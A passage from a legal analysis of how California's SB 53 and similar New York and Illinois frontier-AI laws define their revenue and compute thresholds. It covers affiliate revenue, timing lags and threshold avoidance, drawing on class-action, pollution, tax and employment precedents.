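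*Walters* suggests that a court would prefer to measure revenue from records companies already keep, such as annual accounts, rather than by a special calculation of AI revenue or cash on hand. The decision supports ordinary meaning more than broad coverage. Although the payroll method happened to bring Metropolitan under the law, using annual accounts will sometimes leave a laboratory out of the upper tier.

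### When another company's revenue counts

SB 53 adds the revenue of every affiliate to the developer's own. The control that makes a company an affiliate can be indirect, "through one or more intermediaries". If a holding company controls both a laboratory and a supermarket chain, the supermarkets' sales count toward the laboratory's total.

The law-firm guide *California SB 53* (Acheson and Epstein, 2025) sensibly tells developers to check their "consolidated gross revenue (including affiliates)". A laboratory's own consolidated accounts may not give that figure, because they cover the laboratory and its subsidiaries, while the statute also includes its parent and sister companies. Consolidation also removes sales within the group. If a laboratory sells $300 million of services to a sister company, which resells them to the public for $300 million, adding the two companies' revenues gives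 $600 million, while consolidation gives $300 million. The statute's phrase "collectively had" fits either method. Consolidation is the better reading, because the group received only $300 million from customers and has no more than that to spend on compliance.

Whether an investor's revenue counts depends on "control". Federal securities regulations define an affiliate in almost the same words as SB 53, and define control as the power to direct a company's "management and policies", whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. California's Corporations Code has a similar general definition but requires more than 50% of the voting power for certain purposes. The privacy act lists several tests, including ownership of more than half of any class of voting shares and "a controlling influence over the management". SB 53 contains no percentage, so a court would probably ask who can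 actually direct the developer.

A cloud company might own 30% of a laboratory and supply all its chips. It would have a great deal of influence, but being able to raise prices or refuse a contract would not let it direct the laboratory's management. A veto over selling the laboratory would not change this, since investors often have such vetoes to protect their money. If the cloud company could also choose the chief executive and approve the budget, a court might well find that it controlled the laboratory. All of the cloud company's revenue, not just 30% of it, would then be added to the laboratory's, which would almost certainly move the laboratory into the upper tier.

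If two companies each own half of a laboratory in a joint venture and must agree on every important decision, each can block the other but neither can direct the laboratory alone. A literal reader could conclude that nobody controls it. A court could also find that the two companies control it together, which would add the revenue of both. A purposive reading favors adding it, because both companies can fund the laboratory. In New York and Illinois, the definition of "person" includes a group "acting in concert", so an attorney general could argue that the companies and the laboratory are one developer without proving that either company controls it.

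A non-profit parent can count as an "affiliate". The definition doesn't exclude charities, and a non-profit can control a company without owning most of it. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its foundation held about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%, but the foundation had the right to appoint the board. Under the securities definition, the foundation controls OpenAI and Microsoft probably doesn't. This doesn't change OpenAI's tier, because its own revenue is far above the threshold, but donations to a non-profit parent could change a smaller laboratory's tier. Non-profit accounting generally treats contributions as revenue, so a $600 million gift to a charity that controls a laboratory might put the laboratory in the upper tier, while a $600 million investment in the laboratory would not. The threshold's purpose gives no reason to treat the two differently.

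The literal rule adds the revenue of all companies under common control, with no exception for groups that keep their money separate. This can also seem too broad. An investment fund that controls a laboratory may control forty other companies, and the revenue of all forty would be added even if none of them could lend the laboratory money.

SB 53 doesn't specify when a company must be an affiliate for its revenue to count. If a company with $100 billion in revenue buys a laboratory in March, the company's revenue for the preceding year could count toward the laboratory's total immediately, or only from the next January because the two were unrelated last year. "Together with its affiliates" most naturally refers to the affiliates a developer has now. This reading also fits the law's purpose, since the laboratory can draw on its new parent's money from the day of the purchase. Under it, a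 laboratory that leaves a rich parent stops counting the parent's revenue at once, which matters for companies that split themselves up to stay below the threshold.

### A laboratory that grows from $50 million to $2 billion

The words "preceding calendar year" delay the heavier duties for a fast-growing developer. Suppose a laboratory with no affiliates has $50 million in revenue in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027. It trains its first frontier model in 2027 and releases it that June. Throughout 2027, the relevant revenue is the $50 million from 2026, so the laboratory is only a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028.

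| California duty or penalty | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report when releasing a frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| No false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Add risk-assessment summaries to transparency reports | No | Yes, for new or substantially modified models |
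| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

In June 2027, the laboratory must publish the basic transparency report, but it does not have to explain how it tested whether the model could help someone build a weapon. If the laboratory discovers a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

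When 2028 begins, the law does not require the laboratory to add summaries of risk assessments to its June report. According to the text in AGORA, the duty to include them arises when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, so the laboratory could keep selling the 2027 model without ever publishing them. However, its framework must apply to its "frontier models", which include the one already on sale. SB 53 contains no grace period, so the laboratory should have the framework ready on January 1. It will have had months to prepare after its 2027 revenue passed $500 million.

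In New York, the same laboratory would also have to register with the state in 2028. Current guidance calls for summaries of internal-use risks within 30 days after each quarter, according to a guide in the National Law Review, so the laboratory's first summary would probably be due by April 30. In Illinois, the delay would make little difference to the framework duty, which starts in 2028 for everyone.

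A purposive reader could fairly object to the lag. The laboratory earned $2 billion in the year it released the model and could easily have paid for a framework. By the time the heavier duties begin, the model has been in use for six months, and the laboratory may be about to replace it. But SB 53 seems to contain no words that a court could reinterpret to remove the lag. Title VII's threshold covers the "current or preceding" year, while SB 53's covers only the preceding one, so a judge who added "current" would be changing the test.

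Using the previous year's revenue also lets a developer know its tier for the whole year soon after January 1, and a midyear rise in sales can't change that tier during a training run. The rule is still a little awkward at the turn of the year. New York's financial regulator has told large frontier developers to register by January 1, 2027, only hours after the end of the year whose revenue determines whether they have to. Most will have revenue so far above the threshold that the timing won't matter.

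The lag also applies when revenue falls. If the laboratory's revenue fell to $400 million in 2028, the laboratory would stay in the upper tier until January 1, 2029. For the climate laws, the Air Resources Board proposed a more lenient rule that would use the lower of a company's revenue figures for the previous two fiscal years. Under that rule, the laboratory would reach the upper tier in 2029 at the earliest.

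### An exemption for young firms or a gap in the law

The revenue threshold was originally meant to protect startups. In July 2025, an Assembly committee added a $100 million threshold to the bill "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener cited that amendment at a hearing recorded by CalMatters and said the goal was "not to sweep up startups". By September the threshold had risen to $500 million.

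The argument that the result is an intended exemption rests partly on an exchange at the September hearing. Assemblymember Diane Dixon pointed out that "nefarious actors" might have less than $500 million in revenue and escape notice. Wiener answered that he did not want to give startups the same obligations as "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI", because some would argue that startups lacked the resources. He said the bill was "striking a balance". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that the bill's whistleblower protections would allow employees to report dangerous activities. After hearing this exchange, the committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1.

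However, Wiener's answer doesn't fit a laboratory with billions of dollars and few customers, because that laboratory has the resources. The July draft better fits the view that the drafters cared about resources all along. It would have let the attorney general redefine the covered developers by regulation, so long as the definition applied to "well-resourced" developers at the frontier, and the committee thought the new definition might use "monetary resources". The legislature would have had to act only to add developers that were less well-resourced or significantly behind the frontier, so the attorney general could probably have covered the rich laboratory without new legislation. But the legislature later removed this power and kept revenue as the measure, so the draft is better evidence of what the drafters hoped to achieve than of what the enacted words mean.

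Business groups argued against the revenue threshold on safety grounds. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, as a small company with a very capable model. DeepSeek is a poor example because its model was far below the compute threshold, so its revenue would have made no difference. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The groups also wrote as if the bill covered only developers above the revenue threshold, but the same round of amendments required a basic transparency report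 and incident reporting from the others.

*More on SB 53* puts the objection better when it says that a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The essay is not arguing for wider coverage, since it holds that the law's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size. It also gives the practical reply that expensive compliance programs can protect established companies from new competitors. It further objects that thresholds distort growth, as France's threshold of fifty employees did, because crossing them suddenly raises a company's costs.

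Anthropic, which supported SB 53, defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models". This is true of small companies in general, but it doesn't justify the revenue threshold, which only matters to companies that have already trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. The competition argument is more persuasive, but a company that can pay for a training run of that size can surely pay a few people to write a safety plan. The critics seem to be right that revenue is a bad measure of what such a company can afford, and a measure based on spending would fit the purpose better.

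The exemption view would still probably win in court. Its best authority is *Clackamas Gastroenterology Associates v. Wells* (2003). Deborah Wells, a bookkeeper, sued an Oregon medical clinic under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which applied only to employers with at least fifteen employees. The clinic had that many only if its four doctors, who were also its owners and directors, counted as employees. The Ninth Circuit counted them, relying in part on the act's broad purpose of preventing discrimination.

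The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens found the act's definition of an employee circular and turned to the common law, which looks at control. A court had to ask, for example, whether the clinic could fire the doctors, whether anyone supervised them, and whether they shared in its profits and losses. The Court sent the case back for a decision on those facts. Stevens also wrote that Congress had exempted employers with fewer than fifteen employees to make it easier to enter a market and to protect the competitive position of smaller firms, and that courts had to respect that purpose. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, thought the clinic should not be able to deny that the doctors were employees, because they did the work of employees and had chosen to incorporate for the advantages.

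SB 53's revenue threshold has much the same purpose as the fifteen-employee limit. If an attorney general argued that safety requires a broader definition of revenue, Stevens's answer would apply, which is that the limit has a purpose too. *Clackamas* would be more useful to the attorney general in a dispute over affiliates. The Court considered who was in charge rather than relying on the doctors' titles, and a California judge could do the same with an investor that calls itself passive but chooses the laboratory's managers.

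### Which laboratories are below the line

It is hard to name a laboratory above 10^26 operations and below $500 million in revenue. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* gives Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of companies large enough for the upper tier. Brookings adds Microsoft and estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Brookings's own claim that no model has reached the compute threshold, since a developer must pass both the compute and revenue thresholds. It looks more like a count of the biggest AI companies than the result of applying the definition.

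xAI shows how much the affiliate rule can matter. It was an early developer above 10^26 operations, by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, and its own sales at the time were small. But in March 2025 it combined with the social network X, which had well over $500 million in annual revenue. Without the words "together with its affiliates", xAI might have been the clearest real example of a low-revenue frontier laboratory.

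The most likely candidates for the lower tier are young companies that have raised a lot of money but have few customers. By the end of 2025, Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion and Thinking Machines Lab about $2 billion. Neither had disclosed a training run above 10^26 operations. Developers in the lower tier do not have to register in New York or Illinois, so a company could enter that tier without appearing on any public list until it released a model.

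## When conduct is arranged to stay below a threshold

A developer can stay below a threshold by doing less of whatever the law counts, or by splitting the same amount among several companies, contracts or years. The three state AI laws seem to have no clause that addresses splitting, so a court would have to decide from the definitions whether to add the pieces together. Courts have reached different answers to similar questions about lawsuits, pollution sources and taxes.

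### How firms respond to thresholds

Many French labor laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) estimates the cost of these laws using an economic model in which more capable managers run larger firms, so that without the laws the number of firms would fall smoothly as size rises. French data from 1995 to 2007 instead show an excess of firms just below 50 employees and a shortage above it. From the size of that break, the paper estimates that the laws cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. Its main estimate of the loss to the economy is 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

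Some of this clustering may be due to underreporting. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, writing in the French statistics institute's journal in 2010, found it much weaker in payroll declarations than in tax returns, which suggests that some firms near the threshold report fewer workers than they have. A regulator that received a report of 9.9 × 10^25 operations would similarly wonder whether the developer had kept its training below the threshold or had undercounted the operations.

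*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) studied the American rule that companies must notify the antitrust agencies before completing large mergers. In 2001 the minimum deal size requiring notice rose from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann compared deals between those two sizes, which no longer needed notice, with larger deals that still did. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors became more common among them.

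The merging companies did more deals of a kind that the agencies could no longer easily see, without having to split or disguise them. The $500 million revenue threshold could have a similar effect, since a laboratory below it has less to disclose and might take more risks without trying to avoid the law.

Neither study is much help in predicting how many AI developers will avoid a threshold, because a dozen or so developers are too few to form a visible cluster. The French study suggests that firms respond even to fairly modest costs. A French firm that stops at 49 employees gives up the output of a fiftieth, whereas a corporate group that divides a training run between two subsidiaries keeps the whole model and pays for some paperwork. The group might therefore find avoidance worthwhile even if the duties were light.

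### Lawsuits divided to stay below a limit

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many. Under the Class Action Fairness Act, the defendant can usually move such a case from state to federal court if more than $5 million is at stake. Plaintiffs' lawyers who prefer state court therefore have a reason to keep their claims just below that amount.

In *Beth Freeman v. Blue Ridge Paper Products, Inc* (2008), about 300 Tennessee landowners had sued a paper mill for polluting a river that ran past their property. After the mill first tried to move the case to federal court, the landowners' lawyers divided it into five suits, each limited to $4.9 million and covering a different six-month period but otherwise identical. The landowners' lawyer admitted at oral argument that the only reason for the division was to avoid federal court. The Sixth Circuit voted two to one to add the suits together,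 which brought the amount in dispute to as much as $24.5 million.

Judge John Rogers accepted that plaintiffs may stay in state court by asking for less than $5 million, even if they are entitled to more. Plaintiffs who do this give up the rest. These landowners had given up very little, because their five suits together could bring them almost five times the limit. Rogers confined his ruling to cases with "no colorable basis" for dividing the claims by time, meaning no plausible reason except to frustrate the Act.

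Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey, in dissent, saw no authority for making plaintiffs give a reason for filing separate suits. She reasoned that each discharge of pollution could create a new claim and that state law allowed separate suits. She also argued that the majority's result did not fit the Act's purpose, because Congress had wanted federal courts to hear cases "of national importance" and this one concerned about 25 miles of river in a single county. That objection is a good one, but it would apply equally to a single suit for $24.5 million, which the mill could clearly have moved to federal court.

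The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Tanoh v. Dow Chemical Co* (2009). A group of 664 West Africans sued Dow in Los Angeles, alleging that exposure to a pesticide on banana and pineapple plantations had made them sterile. They filed seven suits, each with fewer than 100 plaintiffs. A separate part of the Act lets defendants move a "mass action" to federal court if the claims of 100 or more people "are proposed to be tried jointly". Dow argued that the plaintiffs had split up to evade this provision.

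Judge Marsha Berzon refused to combine the suits because nobody had proposed trying 100 people's claims together. The Act also excluded cases in which claims "are joined upon motion of a defendant", so Congress had apparently foreseen a request like Dow's and rejected it. She said the Tennessee case was different because each group of plaintiffs in Los Angeles had its own injuries, and dividing them did not let anyone recover more. Like Judge Bybee in the deadline dispute, she gave little weight to the late Senate report, on which the Sixth Circuit had relied.

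The third case, the Supreme Court's *Standard Fire Insurance Co. v. Knowles* (2013), concerned a promise to stay below the limit. Greg Knowles sued his insurer on behalf of hundreds or perhaps thousands of Arkansas policyholders. He stipulated, or formally promised, that the class would seek less than $5 million. The trial judge found that without the stipulation, the claims would have come to slightly more.

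A unanimous Court disregarded the promise, because Knowles could not bind people he did not yet legally represent. Another policyholder might take over the case and ask for the full amount. Justice Breyer added that accepting such promises would "exalt form over substance" and let lawyers turn a $100 million case into 21 suits of just under $5 million. But he confirmed that plaintiffs who can bind themselves may avoid federal court by limiting their claims.

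The results are easier to reconcile than Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *The Aggregation of Separate Actions Under the Class Action Fairness Act* suggested when it described a developing split between the appeals courts. The lawyers in all three cases were apparently trying to stay out of federal court, so their motive cannot explain why the results differ. The Tennessee landowners divided their claims by time, which nothing in the Act addressed, and kept most of what the limit should have made them give up. In the Los Angeles case, the Act addressed who could combine the suits. Knowles's promise had no legal effect on most of the claims it was supposed to limit.

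Later decisions have mostly stayed within these limits. In 2014, the Tenth Circuit declined to extend *Knowles* to separate suits with fewer than 100 plaintiffs each. That year, in *Corber v. Xanodyne Pharmaceuticals*, the Ninth Circuit kept its rule from the Dow case but let drug companies move a set of small suits to federal court, because the plaintiffs had asked a state court to coordinate their cases "for all purposes". The judges treated that request as a proposal for a joint trial. Boranian (2014), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, welcomed the result and called this kind of splitting "one of the more brazen abuses" in the field. The court did not need to find any abuse, since the plaintiffs' request met the statutory test.

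A laboratory that actually stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations resembles a plaintiff who asks for less than $5 million, because it has given up whatever further training would have added. A laboratory that promises to stop there but has reserved chips for another 2 × 10^25 is more like Knowles, and a California or New York court could disregard the promise under the words "intends to use". A laboratory that divides a larger run among several companies it controls keeps the full benefit of that run, as the landowners tried to do.

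### Pollution sources that were not "adjacent"

Four years after the paper mill case, the same appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, refused to add pollution sources together in *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012). Summit owned a gas-processing plant in Michigan and about a hundred wells that supplied it. The plant could emit certain pollutants at just under 100 tons a year, the threshold for an operating permit. Adding the sulfur dioxide from any one well would have put it over the threshold.

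Under an Environmental Protection Agency regulation, several sources count as one only if they are under common control, belong to the same industrial group, and stand on "contiguous or adjacent properties". Summit conceded the first two conditions. Its wells were between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, spread over about 43 square miles, and Summit did not own the land in between. The agency still decided that the properties were adjacent because the plant and wells worked together as a single unit.

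The judges held, two to one, that "adjacent" refers to physical nearness, and told the agency to decide whether the wells were near enough. Modrall Sperling's *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2012) quotes the majority as calling it "an impermissible and illogical stretch" to consider the purpose of two activities when deciding whether they are adjacent.

The paper mill decision would have been difficult to use against Summit. Gas wells have to be drilled where the gas is, and the agency's case did not depend on claiming that Summit had spread them out to escape a permit. More importantly, the regulation already specified when to add sources together. The agency wanted to use the sites' close working relationship to satisfy a condition about distance.

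Bumpers and Williams (2013), in *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on Oil and Gas Aggregation under CAA*, reported that the agency did not intend to follow the decision outside the Sixth Circuit. In 2016 the agency adopted a new definition of "adjacent" for oil and gas sites, based on a quarter-mile distance and shared equipment. An agency can solve the problem this way when it wrote the definition itself. The compute definitions in the state AI laws are statutory, so the closest equivalent would be a legislative amendment.

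### How courts treat tax arrangements

Tax law has the most developed approach to arrangements that meet a statute's words but serve only to lower the tax bill. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another company. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. She therefore set up a new company, had the shares transferred to it, and received them when she dissolved it six days after creating it. She sold the shares for about $133,000. The new company had done no other business.

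Gregory claimed the favorable tax treatment that Congress had given to corporate reorganizations, and her transactions fit the definition's literal terms. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her. Justice George Sutherland accepted that people may lawfully reduce their taxes, and said her motive did not decide the case. He concluded that she had not done what Congress meant by a reorganization, because the new company existed only to transfer the shares to her.

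British courts reached a similar position in *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981). Ramsay had made a taxable gain by selling a farm. It bought a ready-made scheme involving two loans, one of which would rise in value while the other fell by the same amount. The scheme was meant to make the rise tax-free and to turn the fall into a loss that Ramsay could set against the gain. The House of Lords considered the prearranged steps together and found that Ramsay had lost nothing apart from fees. It held that the tax statute did not cover a loss that another step in the scheme was always going to cancel.

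Later British judges explained that, under *Ramsay*, a court first interprets the statute in light of its purpose and then looks realistically at what happened. *Ramsay* did not give courts a special power to strike down tax avoidance, and sometimes the taxpayer wins. In *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance v Mawson* (2004), a finance company bought a gas pipeline, leased it back to the seller, and claimed the tax allowance for buying equipment. Under the surrounding arrangements, the seller could not freely use the money it received. The House of Lords still allowed the claim, because the allowance depended on whether the finance company had spent money on the pipeline, and it had.

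*Rossendale Borough Council v Hurstwood Properties* (2021) concerned a tax on empty commercial buildings. The tax falls on the person "entitled to possession", partly to encourage owners to bring buildings back into use. Owners leased empty buildings to newly formed companies with no assets or business, which took over the liability, paid nothing, and were soon dissolved or liquidated. The UK Supreme Court held that the phrase normally refers to the person with the real ability to decide whether to use the building. On the facts alleged, that was still the owner, so the councils' claims could go to trial. The court rejected the councils' alternative argument that it should disregard the new companies' separate legal existence.

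That refusal matters for AI developers because a court that applies the same method to a compute threshold also needs a word to interpret. The owners lost because of what "entitled to possession" meant. A court could similarly ask what really happened when it interprets "trained", "used" or "person", but not when it reads the number, since 6 × 10^25 operations is a fixed quantity.

### Whether the tax approach applies elsewhere

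If *Ramsay* is ordinary interpretation, there is no obvious reason to confine it to tax. In *Knowles*, a case about which court should hear a lawsuit, the Supreme Court objected to exalting form over substance. Sutherland had used nearly the same language in *Gregory*, when he refused to exalt "artifice above reality". But *Summit* shows that a court may refuse to look past form when it thinks a word has a settled meaning.

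Some reasons for the approach are stronger in tax law than in AI safety law. Tax authorities deal with an enormous number of arrangements, many designed by professionals who sell the same scheme repeatedly. Money can also move in a circle and end where it began, which gives a judge a good reason to say that nothing happened. But the operations in a training run really take place. A company that trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations has to pay for the chips and electricity, and the training changes the model. In that respect the company resembles the finance company that really bought the pipeline.

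American tax law does not readily treat related companies as one either. In *Moline Properties v. Commissioner* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a company is a separate taxpayer if it has a business purpose or carries on a business, even if one person owns all of it. A company with its own engineers that ran a training job for three months would probably pass that test, while a shell that lasted six days would probably fail it.

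The closest comparison outside tax may be an employment case. Plaintiffs sometimes try to bring a small employer under the federal discrimination laws by asking courts to count the employees of affiliated companies as well. In *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit held that common ownership and close cooperation between companies were not enough to justify this. He would count the affiliates' employees if ordinary company law would let a creditor of one company collect from another, if an enterprise had split itself into small companies for the express purpose of avoiding the discrimination laws, or if the parent had directed the discriminatory act.

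Posner's second situation is the kind of avoidance that might worry an AI regulator, and he was willing to add the companies together without a clause requiring it. But the remark was not necessary to his decision, and other courts use a broader test that looks at shared management and operations. His approach would also require the regulator to prove why a group organized itself as it did. The case is still useful because it concerned the same kind of small-business threshold as *Clackamas*.

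### Two sister companies, one model

Suppose a parent company owns two subsidiaries, X and Y. X trains a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^25 operations and gives the parameters to Y. Y trains the model further with another 6 × 10^25 operations and releases it. The group had $3 billion in revenue last year and has never trained a larger model.

As with the unrelated companies A and B, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations makes this a frontier model under all three state laws, but neither company has itself used more than 10^26. The definitions add affiliates together only for revenue. In the New York text published by the New York State Senate, for example, "together with its affiliates" appears in the definition of a large frontier developer but not in the definition of a frontier developer.

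The group's duties depend largely on whether the law attributes all the operations to someone. If X or Y is a frontier developer, the group's $3 billion puts it in the upper tier. If neither is, the group may have no duties for this model. The answers in the table are inferences from the wording, and the last row repeats the case of unrelated companies for comparison.

| Who does the training | California | New York | Illinois |
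|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs both stages | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sister companies follow one plan | Arguable | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Sister companies agree on the second stage only after the first has ended | Arguable, but weaker | Arguable | Probably covered |
| An unrelated company downloads the model and continues training it | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Arguable |

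#### New York's "group of persons acting in concert"

New York's definition of "person" includes "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". If X and Y planned the two stages together, they seem to be such a group. If so, the group is the person who trained the model, and it has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It intended to use that many from the beginning, so it became a frontier developer on the first day of X's run.

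This reading is literal and also serves the law's purpose. The group receives the same model as a single company would, and it can coordinate safety work across both stages. Without this reading, a group could avoid the compute threshold by passing a model trained with 10^27 operations through eleven subsidiaries, each of which used about 9.1 × 10^25. Splitting the training this way would be much like the 21 lawsuits that worried Breyer.

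X and Y would answer that the legislature chose a specific way to add companies together and used it only for revenue. If "person" already joined related companies, "together with its affiliates" might seem unnecessary. That objection is not very strong, because affiliation and acting in concert cover different companies, so neither phrase makes the other redundant. A supermarket chain under the same parent as X is an affiliate of X but has not acted in concert with it on a model. Two unrelated laboratories that run a joint project may act in concert without being affiliates.

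They might also argue that "group of persons acting in concert" is standard wording that nobody wrote with training runs in mind. That may well be true, since California's campaign-finance law has long defined "person" in nearly the same terms, and the wording in the AI bills probably came from there or from a similar statute. But a court normally applies a definition even to uses its drafters didn't consider, and two companies with one owner, one plan and one model are a central example of a group acting in concert.

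The phrase could cover people the legislature may not have expected. Suppose thousands of volunteers connect their own computers to train an open model, and the training uses more than 10^26 operations. Because they are acting together, they might all belong to the "person" who trained it. It would be odd to hold someone who lent a single graphics card responsible for an incident report. A court could avoid this by limiting the group to the people who directed the training, which would still include X and Y if both helped plan the run.

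The timing of the plan could matter. If X finished its stage and only later agreed to let Y continue, the two were not acting in concert when X used the first 6 × 10^25 operations. A literal reader might say that the group used only the second half. An attorney general could reply that the definition covers however much the group's members have used to train this model, and does not require the group to have existed throughout. Either reading is possible. The law's purpose would favor the attorney general's, since the group can assess the finished model equally well no matter when it made its plan.

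#### Two ways to cover the companies in Illinois

The engrossed text of Illinois SB 315, the version prepared after amendments, also includes a "group of persons acting in concert" in its definition of "person", so the argument about X and Y as a group could be made there too. An Illinois attorney general could also treat Y alone as the frontier developer, as with company B, because the bill's definition of that term omits the words about how much "the person has used".

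In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, Latham & Watkins calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical" and advises that a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois if it operates there. That advice is sound, but the reverse does not follow, because X and Y could have duties in Illinois and New York and none in California.

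#### California without the same words

SB 53's list of definitions, as reproduced by AGORA, does not define "person" or mention groups acting in concert. On the most straightforward reading, X and Y are therefore separate persons, and neither has used enough computing power to be a frontier developer.

The omission may have been deliberate. The vetoed SB 1047 defined "person" with the same phrase about groups, so the wording was available to the drafters. Legislators also included affiliates in SB 53's revenue test but left them out of its compute test, two definitions away. A court that followed *Tanoh* or *Summit* would give these choices a lot of weight. An attorney general could reply that SB 53 was a new and narrower bill and that its drafters may have thought "person" needed no definition, which is possible, but the words would still be missing from the statute.

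A better argument would be that, even under the definition, one person used the whole amount. Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. If X and Y own the model together and share the income from it, they may have formed a partnership or joint venture. Lawyers ordinarily treat a partnership as a person, and that partnership would have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The group could weaken this argument by having X sell the model to Y for a fixed price and keep no claim on later profits.

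The parent company might also count as the person. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a parent company was not liable for pollution at its subsidiary's chemical plant just because it owned the subsidiary and supervised it in the normal way. But the parent could be liable for its own conduct if it had managed or directed the plant's handling of pollution. By the same reasoning, a parent has arguably "used" all the computing power itself if it chose the model's design, reserved the chips for both stages and told both teams what to do, but probably not if it only approved the two budgets.

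A court could accept either argument without changing the definition or ignoring the companies' separate existence. Both depend on evidence about who did what, so a California attorney general would want the group's chip contracts, engineering records and internal messages. If the same engineers ran both stages on the same machines and only their employer changed halfway through, a judge could find that one company had really done all the training. *Gregory* would then be quite a close precedent, because the second company would have contributed little except its name.

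If X and Y are real businesses and the parent kept its distance, the attorney general has to rely on the statute's purpose. The best argument combines Posner's exception for enterprises that deliberately split up with the Sixth Circuit's reasoning about the five lawsuits. The group has kept all the benefit of a 1.2 × 10^26 run, and allowing the division would let any company with good legal advice avoid the compute threshold. That would come closer to defeating the statute than leaving one low-revenue laboratory in the lower tier.

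The group also has a strong answer. The class-action cases decided only which court would hear a claim, while accepting this argument would impose duties and possibly penalties on companies outside the ordinary meaning of a definition. SB 53 leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature, so a court might think legislators should add the missing rule on affiliates. A California judge would probably prefer to decide the case on who "used" the computing power, and might rule for the group if the evidence on that point was weak.

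A good business reason for the division would help the group more in some courts than in others. Suppose X had been the group's research company for ten years and Y had always turned its research into products. That history would be at least a "colorable basis" under the Sixth Circuit's test, and it would take the group outside Posner's exception. It would help the group little in New York, because companies can act in concert for good reasons.

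## Who decides what the thresholds mean in California, New York and Illinois

Officials will have to decide whether the law covers companies like X and Y before any judge does. Many developers will accept that decision because a lawsuit would cost them more than writing a short report.

### The officials who read the thresholds first

In California, the attorney general interprets the thresholds by choosing whom to sue. SB 53 creates no register of developers. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may write regulations only to let developers comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule. Because the legislature expressly granted such a narrow power, a court is unlikely to infer a broader one. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026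 over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents. Whatever it alleges, that case is unlikely to test the thresholds, because OpenAI could hardly deny being a large frontier developer.

New York divides the work between two offices. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she was still hiring for it. The second is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT opened a registration portal for large frontier developers on November 10.

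After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can also impose the penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. The developer could then ask a state court to review the decision. New York's first ruling on a threshold may therefore come from a dispute over a fairly small fine. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register.

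The disclosure statement will help DIGIT decide who counts as an affiliate. The New York State Senate text requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and lets DIGIT require other information on the form. But only large frontier developers have to file. A laboratory that wrongly concludes that a rich investor doesn't control it will file nothing, so DIGIT won't receive the list that might have exposed the mistake.

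In Illinois, the attorney general will enforce the main penalties from 2027, and the state will collect disclosure statements much as New York does.

DIGIT appears to have proposed no rule on compute, revenue or affiliates by mid-November 2026. The guidance described in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* deals with registration, amended incident reports and the dates for quarterly filings. The guide gives only the statute's tests for who must register. It advises developers to record their "computing assumptions" and their affiliates' revenue in a memorandum. That is good advice, because a developer that chose a reasonable counting method before training will be more believable than one that chose a method after the attorney general contacted it.

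### How each state's highest court reads a statute

California's Supreme Court is more willing than the highest courts of New York and Illinois to interpret a law by its purpose. *Lungren v. Deukmejian* (1988) arose after the governor nominated Dan Lungren as state treasurer and the Assembly confirmed him but the Senate refused. Under the state constitution, a nominee took office if he was "neither confirmed nor refused confirmation by both" houses within 90 days. Lungren argued that he could take office because only one house had refused him.

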